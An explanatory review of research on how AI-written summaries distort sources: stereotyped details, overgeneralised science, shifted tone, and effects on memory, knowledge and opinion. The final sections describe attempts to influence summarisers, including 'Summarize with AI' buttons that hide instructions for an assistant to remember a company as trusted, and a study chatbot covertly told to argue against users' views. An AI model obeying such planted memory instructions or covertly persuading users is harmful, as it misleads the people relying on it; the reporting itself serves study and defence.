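According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the auditors wrote 200 fictional news stories, each in four versions that varied the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The summaries mentioned the ethnicity of white characters 53% of the time, compared with 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian characters. Every version stated the character's ethnicity, so the model treated it as more worth mentioning for some groups than for others.

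Another test measured how often summaries added details that weren't in the source. Each of more than 70,000 short texts mentioned two people with different jobs, such as a surgeon and a nurse, and used a pronoun, such as "she", that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity, but 77% of the summaries linked the pronoun to one person. Of those, 67% followed the gender stereotype for the job and the rest went against it.

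The auditors also wrote 900 ambiguous texts about traits such as religion, disability and sexual orientation. In one text, one of two clients had tested positive, and the model attributed the result to the gay client. The model invented a link like this in 15% of cases, and 72% of those links followed a stereotype (about 11% of all cases). Google's Gemma 3 1B, a third of the size, did so in 6% of cases, and 59% of those links followed a stereotype (about 3.5% of all cases). A smaller model can therefore make this mistake less often.

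AppleInsider quotes the auditors' caution that their texts are "synthetic constructions" rather than natural notifications. Most real messages make clear who "she" is, so the 77% isn't an estimate of how often people see this error. Apple lists avoiding stereotypes and systemic biases among its principles for AI. After the audit, it announced a new generation of models, developed with the help of Google's Gemini (*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, 2026).

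### What a swap test can't settle

A swap test can show that a name or pronoun changed a summary, but not that the change was wrong. A patient's sex changes which illnesses are likely, so a good medical summary might stress different symptoms for men and women. Seshadri and colleagues also added clubs and awards to some résumés to match the person's background, and faithful summaries of those résumés should differ. Rickman avoided the problem by removing records where gender mattered to the case, such as those with a history of domestic violence, so the study can't show how models summarise such records.

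The swap also has to produce a believable person. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested how models judge the urgency of emergency patients. In one set of tests, changing only the name or only the stated gender altered 18 to 19% of decisions, while changing both altered 11.7%. A patient called Mary whom the notes describe as a man may confuse a model without revealing much about how it treats men or women. Name swaps also can't detect whether a model misreads a dialect, because they don't change how the person speaks.

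Results for one model don't reliably predict results for another. Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year and are about the same size, but only Gemma wrote differently about women. None of these studies of summaries tested a model released in 2026. Audits of medical decisions have tested some newer models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests of five models in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of urgency ratings. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the urgency of women's cases more than twice as often as men's, while GPT-4.1-Nano's errors were nearly even. But a model that gives men and women the same ratings could still describe them differently, so these audits can't replace tests of summaries.

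## How do summaries change the certainty and tone of their sources?

A summary can favour a product, a treatment or a policy by making the evidence for it sound stronger than it does in the source. Often this takes no more than deleting a few words. Suppose an invented study ends with this sentence:

> Among 84 office workers with mild back pain, daily stretching may have slightly reduced pain over six weeks.

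Three successive summaries could shorten it like this:

1. "Daily stretching may have reduced back pain." This drops the office workers, along with the six weeks and the word "slightly".
2. "Daily stretching reduced back pain." Now the doubt is gone too.
3. "Daily stretching reduces back pain." Without the past tense, a result from one group of people has become a general rule.

In this example, omission leads to unfaithfulness, although the two are usually separate faults. None of the summaries adds a new topic, but the last one makes a claim that the study doesn't support. A physiotherapist who read only that summary might recommend stretching to a builder with severe pain.

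### Broad conclusions from narrow studies

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for these changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts, 100 from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and 100 from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarized full articles about clinical studies.

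Two researchers read the conclusions in every source and summary. They classed a text as broad if its conclusions had at least one of these features:

- A generic statement, which describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense.
- A recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients".

A third researcher classified 100 of the texts by the same criteria, without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the other two.

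In one case, the source reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the doses and the time limit.

Only 20% of the medical abstracts had broad conclusions. These are the shares for the models' summaries of the same abstracts, with three different prompts:

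| Model | Simple prompt | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

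Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to have broad conclusions. That number is an odds ratio, which can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. In the table, 89% of the summaries have broad conclusions, about four and a half times the 20% of abstracts that do.

Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The two Llama models are the clearest evidence, because the researchers ran both at the same settings. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries weren't significantly broader than the abstracts. That advice looks safer for Claude 2 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share of 40% was twice that of the abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. All ten models date from early 2025 or before,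 so the rates may be quite different for models released in 2026.

For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short summaries of medical studies written by experts for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The ratio ranged from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. The models might have compared better with writers in a university press office, who have more reason to exaggerate.

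A broad conclusion isn't always a mistake. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their sources and didn't judge whether the evidence would have justified a broader claim. When DeepSeek changed a source's statement that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers to "is associated", they counted the change just as much as the one about dulaglutide. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense, while 88 of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals already had broad conclusions. So part of the gap in medicine may come from a house style that the models didn't follow.

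Tense can't explain all of it, though. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo turned a limited statement into a generic one in 51 of 200 summaries and changed past tense to present in 41. It added a recommendation in only five, which is somewhat reassuring because a new recommendation is probably the most dangerous of the three changes.

### Asking for accuracy made things worse

The last column of the table shows results for a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Surprisingly, this prompt roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt. DeepSeek's share rose from 46% to 87%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. The other prompt, which told models to take a deep breath and work step by step, had no consistent effect.

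Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to what happens when people are told not to think of a pink elephant and then think of one. They haven't tested this explanation, and nothing else in their study supports it. A more mundane possibility is that the prompt didn't specify what counts as an inaccuracy. "Stretching reduces back pain" doesn't look wrong unless somebody checks who took part in the stretching study. That could explain why the prompt didn't improve the summaries, but not why it made them worse.

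Peters and Chin-Yee tested only one wording, so their study provides little evidence about more specific instructions, such as "use the past tense and say who took part". They suggest that developers could automatically add a request for the past tense to users' prompts, but they didn't test this.

Asking a model directly about a paper's caveats may work better than asking it generally to be accurate. The 2026 study *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* compared models' and experts' answers to set questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers, though they left out some information that the experts included. When a question asked about a paper's limitations, the models tended to list more than the experts did. Some of these limitations drew partly on background knowledge, so not all of them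 would belong in a faithful summary. But if a model can list a study's limitations when asked, it probably has the ability to find them even when it omits them from a summary.

### When praise becomes neutral

Tone can change even when every fact and caveat survives. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarise 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The rate of changed tone is

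framing change = (summaries whose label differs from the source's) / (all summaries)

They also measured how much summaries relied on the beginning of the source. A program cut each source into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each third. A summary counted as relying on the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05.

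| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Leans on beginning, reviews | Leans on beginning, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

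On average, the models changed the tone of the source text in 26.42% of summaries and favored its beginning in 10.12%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reported 21.86% and 5.94%. The averages rose because Alessa and colleagues added the two newest models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, after a reviewer asked about them. Those two changed the tone in about 36% of their summaries.

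Some of the changes may be labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 reviews, 92% were right. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if the tone never changed. Three of the six models had about that rate of change on reviews. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a review with a mixed tone is likely to have a summary with a mixed tone, so the true share of pairs wrongly counted as changed should be lower. Still, small differences in this table don't mean much.

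The four models in the earlier version didn't generally make sources sound better. In reviews, their most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6 to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. In interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

### Would you buy these headphones?

Researchers had 70 people read either original reviews or generated summaries of products such as headsets and radios, to test whether a change of tone affects decisions. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading a review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

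For the experiment, Alessa and colleagues chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The four models in the earlier version did this in only about 4% of their summaries of reviews. The experiment is good evidence that a falsely positive tone can sway a shopper, but it doesn't show that generated summaries increase sales overall. The summaries might even reduce sales, since they more often changed praise to a neutral tone.

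Some human writers dropped this condition when they summarised the experiment. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* opens with the claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary, and mentions only much later that the researchers picked extreme examples. The figure is also a gap of about 31 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%. Live Science reported that models hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products, but that number comes from a separate test in which models judged whether news stories were true.

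### Is a change of tone a mistake?

One of the paper's anonymous reviewers argued that a summary has to emphasise something, so a shift in tone could be reasonable editorial judgement. The reviewer also pointed out that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues accepted the second point, but replied to the first that a summary of a product review should keep the customer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid.

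The area chair, who weighed the peer reviews, agreed about product reviews but not about interviews, because there would be no point in summarising an interview if every part mattered equally. This seems right. If a factory owner talks for ten minutes about the company's history and two about a fatal accident, the interview as a whole might count as neutral, but a good summary for a safety inspector would be negative.

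The same objection applies to the measure of position. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024), Claude 2's position bias disappeared when the researchers shuffled the text of financial reports, which suggests that the model had been selecting text for its content. Alessa and colleagues didn't shuffle their sources.

The researchers tried 18 remedies, including one that summarises each third of the source separately and another that makes negative words less likely. UC San Diego reports that none worked for every model and situation, and that some made the models less reliable in other ways. Making negative words less likely is particularly risky because it could also hide a fair complaint.

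### When summaries become data

Economists use language models to turn company reports into numbers, such as a count of the risks a company faces. In *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (revised July 2026), Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal separate errors of omission from errors of injection, in which the model adds content. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they applied this distinction to the annual risk disclosures and quarterly earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries.

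Omitting information and injecting it can mislead researchers in opposite ways. Suppose one company's report lists 10 risks and another's lists 20, but each summary has room for only eight. A researcher who counted the risks in the summaries would find the two companies equally risky. Now suppose a model summarises a bank's 2007 report, and its training data included news that the bank failed a year later. If the model adds a danger that the bank never mentioned, the researcher might conclude that bank reports predict failures.

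Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that forecasts from text are valid only if there is no "training leakage", which is overlap between the model's training data and the texts under study. They also prove that a model can be nearly right about every text and still produce a meaningful error in the final estimate.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which push results in a consistent direction and so don't cancel out in an average. The errors in Peters and Chin-Yee's study were mostly systematic. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three. A database built from such summaries would make medical findings look more general than they are, however many studies it included.

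*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) also found systematic errors when models analyzed interviews. All three models marked most themes as present too often, which resembles injection.

The choice of model can change the sign of an estimated effect. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models rate the same work tasks for their exposure to AI. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest. When the researchers used the ratings to estimate effects in US counties, one model's ratings gave a significant negative effect and another's gave a positive effect that wasn't significant. The models produced ratings rather than summaries, but a researcher who counts risks in summaries generated by one model also depends on that model's judgement.

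### Why do caveats disappear?

Length limits may explain some of the change, because caveats take up words. When Trienes and colleagues shortened summaries of clinical trials, for example, statistical significance was among the first details to disappear. But a word limit can't explain the change of tense from "reduced" to "reduces", since both are one word. It also doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.3 broadened many more conclusions than Claude 2 when both had the same prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't vary the length limit, so their study can't show how much it contributes.

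They suggest instead that models learned the habit from their training text, since scientists and journalists also often overgeneralise. Most of the abstracts from general science journals had broad conclusions, which fits this idea. But a model's training text also includes a lot of careful medical writing, and nobody in the study tested the idea by changing the training text.

They also suggest that the people who rate models' answers during training give higher marks to clear, confident statements than to hedged ones. As support, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one model, which could differ from the others in many ways.

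Apart from the prompts, the researchers mainly varied temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less probable next word. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0, where the software always picks the most probable word, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. This fits poorly with both of their explanations, because if training had made sweeping statements the most probable choice, a temperature of 0 should have produced more of them. However, only 400 of the summaries used that setting, and they came from only some of the models, so the effect might not hold for the models that overgeneralised most.

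## How far do summaries change what readers believe and decide?

A slanted summary matters only if it changes what its readers believe or do. Alessa and colleagues' experiment showed that a falsely positive summary can sway a shopper, but it covered only one kind of decision. Other researchers have tested how summaries affect people's memories, knowledge and political opinions.

### A collision missing from 19 of 20 summaries

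*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) reports two studies. One measured how well consumer AI systems summarise a video, and the other measured how reading a summary with a false detail affects people's memory of a video.

In a test reported in SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised two 25-second animations five times. Both animations showed a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian, and they were almost identical except that one had a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign. Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things that weren't in the video, such as extra vehicles.

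The models had room to mention the collision, because the prompt asked for at least 300 words about a 25-second clip. But one summary stated that the pedestrian never entered the road, which suggests that the model misread the video rather than judged the collision unimportant. The result is therefore weak evidence about what models treat as important, though it does show that a long, fluent summary can omit the most important fact in its source. Twenty summaries of two animations also can't give a general error rate, and the researchers didn't test how the omission would affect anyone's memory.

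### One false detail in the summary

In the memory study, 331 people watched one of the two videos. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions. The researchers had edited the summaries so that some people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. Among those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Guessing would be right half the time, so some readers must have picked the wrong sign because of the summary.

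Sim and colleagues also told some people that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that this made no difference, and that people who trusted AI less were no better protected. An "AI-generated" label may therefore do little to protect a reader who has no reason to doubt a particular detail.

The 39-point gap probably overstates the harm, because the study compared a misleading summary with an accurate one, which may have reminded people of a sign they had forgotten. Part of the gap would then reflect help from the accurate summary. The test also can't show whether the misleading summary changed people's memories, since someone who never noticed the sign might trust the text and give the same wrong answer.

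Timing probably matters too. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Loftus, Miller and Burns showed slides of a similar accident to 1,242 people. Misleading information impaired memory more when people received it just before the memory test than right after the slides. Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary shortly before the test, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts. But a police officer who reads a summary of body-camera footage before writing a report also recalls events shortly after reading a summary.

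In another experiment, people read an article and then either read an AI-written summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. The summary or chatbot was either honest or misleading. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, participants then answered 15 questions about the article's content, five of them about false information. The MIT Media Lab reports that misleading chats produced significantly more false memories than misleading summaries did. Results about chatbots may therefore overstate the effect of summaries, even when both contain the same false claims.

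### Better recall but shallower knowledge

A summary can also change what people learn, even when all its facts are right. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 people, who learned about a topic from either a language model's synthesis or ordinary web links. Those who used the synthesis reported shallower knowledge, even when both sources contained the same core facts.

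infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) describes a test in which 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found advice based on a model's synthesis less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the fact that people who use web links have to find, compare and combine the information themselves, while a synthesis has already done that work. If they are right, choosing better facts for the summary wouldn't solve the problem. However, the participants had little reason to try hard. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Someone about to plant a garden or sign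 a lease might read a summary more carefully, or read its sources too.

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about historical events in which people who read AI-generated summaries scored higher on tests of factual knowledge than people who read Wikipedia articles or blog posts by experts.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different skills and compared summaries with different alternatives. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a finished text and asked about its contents, and a clear, short text is easy to remember. Melumad and Yun compared a finished text with a search and asked people to use what they had learned. A summary may therefore be better for a student who needs the date of a strike, while links may be better for one who has to explain why the strike failed.

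Karell and colleagues also found that politically slanted AI summaries improved recall as much as the others did. A quiz on the facts would therefore not show that a reader had learned them from a slanted summary. Two summaries can give the same date for an event and the same number of people involved, yet leave opposite impressions of who was to blame.

### Opinions after one search

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI summaries on search results pages change opinions. The study showed 2,004 people mock results pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top of the page or in the middle.

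Readers of the benefit summaries had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than people who saw no summary, and readers of the harm summaries had attitudes 0.27 standard deviations less favourable. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a change of 0.25 puts the average reader of a benefit summary at about the 60th percentile of people who saw no summary.

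The effects on people's intentions and their support for policies were less consistent. Summaries about harms lowered both by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Summaries about benefits raised them by less than 0.1, too little to distinguish from no effect. The two effects did not differ significantly when compared directly, so these results don't show that warnings persuade better than good news.

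Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top changed attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations. For benefit summaries, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about an issue and on people who trusted AI more. Trust made no difference in the memory study, perhaps because people need to trust a source to accept its opinion but not to absorb a passing detail about a road sign.

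### The model's own slant and a slant on request

Xu and colleagues decided in advance which side each summary would take. Their experiment therefore shows how a one-sided summary can affect readers, but not whether an ordinary request produces a summary slanted enough to do so.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) studies "latent" slants, which appear when nobody asks for them, alongside slants that a prompt requests. According to *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read accounts by GPT-4o or Wikipedia of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of American student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies.

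Only the comparison between Wikipedia and GPT-4o's unprompted accounts tests the effect of default summaries. Karell said that accurate accounts could influence readers' opinions even when nobody had asked the model to persuade them. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects "modest" but adds that they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The accounts with a requested slant test how far a person who controls the prompt could shift readers' opinions.

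This is the most direct evidence that a model's own choices can change opinions, but Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, so either account could be the slanted one. The accounts could also differ in more than their politics. Karell and colleagues' other experiments suggest that GPT-4o's texts are easier to remember than Wikipedia's, so they might influence readers more even if both made the same arguments. The experiment also covered only two events and one 2024 model.

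### Eight weeks with a chatbot that takes sides

In all these experiments, the researchers put a text in front of people who had agreed to read it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people decide for themselves what to talk about. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota took part. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers divided them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

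- For the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the conversation gave it a natural opening.
- The control group used the same chatbot without this instruction.
- The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

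Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. The team estimated that in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would change the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments might have no effect on the result.

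The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income with the stealth group. Only a third of the group had encountered the subject in the first five weeks, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even with these additions, the chatbot brought up the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

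Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who heard the argument, the effect on them was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034/0.51), still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their opinions didn't move any further. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

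### What this means for a slanted summary

The 1-point shift produced by the covert arguments isn't a reliable estimate of how far a quiet slant in summaries moves opinion. The effect of a summary could be larger, because the chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment to insert a remark into a conversation about something else, while a person who asks for a summary of the debate about basic income gets the slanted text as the whole answer. It could also be smaller, because a reader gets no reply to objections and may only skim the summary.

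A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. During the four weeks of ordinary use, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

| What people saw | Compared with | Change in opinion (standard deviations) |
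|---|---|---|
| One-sided summary on a search page (Xu and colleagues) | No summary | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Covert arguments over eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | Unmodified chatbot | 0.03 |
| Favourable view of social media (Velez and colleagues) | Balanced view | 0.17 |
| One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Conversation about another topic | 0.36 |

The topics and questions differed, so small differences between these rows mean little. But effects were several times greater when the researchers made sure that people spent time on the subject. Somebody who asks for a summary of a political issue is probably more like the people who discussed social media than those who heard a few remarks about basic income, but the researchers didn't test that.

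All four rows also concern a slant that researchers asked for, and the slant in a default summary might be much weaker. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they say that a chatbot drawing on biased sources could have larger effects.

### Why readers seldom notice an omission

People in the stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did (by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations), and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this limits what a company could get away with, because users may leave and outside auditors can look for politicised answers.

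This protection is probably weaker against omissions. People in the stealth group could see the arguments for or against basic income and ask themselves why they were there. If a summary of a drug trial leaves out that nobody over 75 took part, readers have no odd sentence to make them suspicious. They would have to read the report to find the omission, and the summary was meant to save them from doing that.

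Readers may also treat silence as information. Suppose 30% of drugs of a certain kind have a serious side effect, and their trial reports always mention it. A reader thinks that summaries of these reports include the side effect 95% of the time. When a summary doesn't mention one, the reader should put the chance that the drug has it at

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 2%

If summaries really include the side effect only half the time, the correct figure is

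(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 18%

The reader has reasoned correctly from a false belief about how the summariser selects information, and so has underestimated the risk by a factor of more than eight. To avoid this error, the reader would need to know how often summaries leave out this kind of information, not just that they leave things out. Companies that offer summaries rarely publish such figures.

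The invented numbers illustrate how an omission could mislead someone, but they don't measure how often this happens. Sim and colleagues tested false details, and the covert chatbot added arguments, so neither isolated the effect of omission. Xu and colleagues came closer, because a summary about benefits leaves out the harms, but such a summary also contains arguments for the benefits. To test omission directly, researchers could give two groups faithful summaries of the same trial that differ only in whether they mention that it had no participants over 75, then ask each group whether to prescribe the drug to an 80-year-old.

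### Could small effects add up?

A change of 1 percentage point could matter when a summary reaches many people, and billions use Google's search summaries. If a tenth of the voters in an electorate of two million read a summary that shifted their vote by 1 point, 2,000 votes would change, which could decide a close election.

Newspapers also have slants and large readerships, but their slants differ. Suppose 100 editors each summarise the same debate, and their slants are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The average slant of the 100 summaries then has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 point, because most of the differences cancel out. If the editors all use the same model, their summaries share its slant, and averaging doesn't reduce it. Switching to a competitor's model may not help much, since Trienes and colleagues found that models from different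 companies keep much of the same information.

This argument is about what could happen, and none of these studies measured such an effect on a whole population. It depends on three assumptions that could each be wrong: that default summaries lean the same way on a given issue, that their readers don't get the missing side elsewhere, and that the effects last until readers make a decision.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that, overall, summaries of news articles were less politically biased than the articles. But on some subjects, summaries of neutral articles leaned left more often than right. For gender and diversity, 14% leaned left and 3% leaned right. For abortion, the figures were 10% and 4%. When summaries of neutral articles were slanted, they also tended to lean the same way as the publisher. Among neutral articles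 from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% got a left-leaning one. A model could therefore make the news more balanced on average and still push a large audience in one direction on a single issue.

Karell's suggestion that small effects could build up with frequent use is also unproven. In seven weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues detected no effect of the covert arguments in any week and no clear sign that one was growing. But most people heard the arguments only a few times, if at all, so this was a weak test of what years of daily summaries might do.

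People may also ask about politics too rarely for the effect to matter much. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during a week in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. But search summaries can appear without anyone asking for them, so the chatbot figure may be a poor guide to how many people see political summaries.

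*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a broader objection. Models beat expert human persuaders in experiments, and any campaign can use them, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence that they persuade people on a similar scale in the real world. This is a good reason not to forecast real-world effects by multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of users. It is less reassuring about an unintended slant, because there would be no campaign to expose, and a 1-point shift across a whole country would be hard to distinguish from other changes in opinion. A search company could measure the effect of such a slant by giving randomly chosen users differently balanced summaries for several months and surveying them before and after.

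## Who can influence what a summary puts first?

A search company could run that experiment because it controls its summaries, but other people can influence them too. Suppose a resident asks an AI search tool about the cycle lane. The resident chooses how to word the question. A shopkeepers' group has published a page against the lane, and a search system picks that page and a few others as sources. A developer has trained the model that summarises these pages and written its standing instructions, and a government may restrict what the model can write. Researchers have shown that some of these people can bias the summary. For others, there is evidence only of attempts, or only an argument that they could do it.

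### Speaking to the notetaker

In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) predict that people will adapt what they say in meetings to the program that summarises it. They compare this to search-engine optimisation, which means writing web pages so that search engines rank them highly. For example, a manager whose project ran over budget might present its efficiency gains as the main point, worded like a summary. If colleagues later treat the summary as an impartial record, the overrun may be forgotten.

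Evron and Schneier didn't test this in real meetings, so the influence is possible but unproven. In the closest measurement, from Wang and colleagues' work on compaction, one summarizer kept instructions more often when they were labelled as important. This suggests that emphasis helps a little, at least in summaries of an agent's history. Choosing when to speak would be less reliable, because some models favour early speakers and others late ones.

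A reader commenting on the blog version of *AI Summarization Optimization* (Schneier and Evron, 2025) objected that speakers already kept their points short and repeated them to help people remember. Rowe (2026) adds in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics* that whoever writes and shares the notes has always controlled the story of a meeting. Both are right that the behaviour is old, but a human notetaker who knows that a colleague is exaggerating can leave the remark out, while a program may have only the transcript to work from.

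People can influence summaries by publishing web pages. TechSpot describes a BBC journalist who published false information in a blog post and later found Google's AI repeating it. This case shows that such influence is possible, but not how common it is. Sometimes it's unclear whether anyone intended the influence. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note on the betting site Polymarket that credited the Financial Times with news of a deal between the US and Iran. The link led to a site in a pro-Russian network, but that doesn't show that the network wrote the page for AI systems.

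### Buttons that ask for more than a summary

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

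The hidden instruction is aimed mainly at later answers, because many assistants store notes about a user between conversations. Someone might click the button on a financial blog and, weeks later, ask for a summary of the day's cryptocurrency news. If the assistant had stored the instruction, it might rely too heavily on that blog. Microsoft describes a similar hypothetical case involving a news outlet.

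Microsoft gives no success rate for these attempts, but says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It also says that it has added protections to its Copilot assistant and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count covers only links in email traffic, so it isn't an estimate of how many websites do this.

### Five models and 35 Senate races

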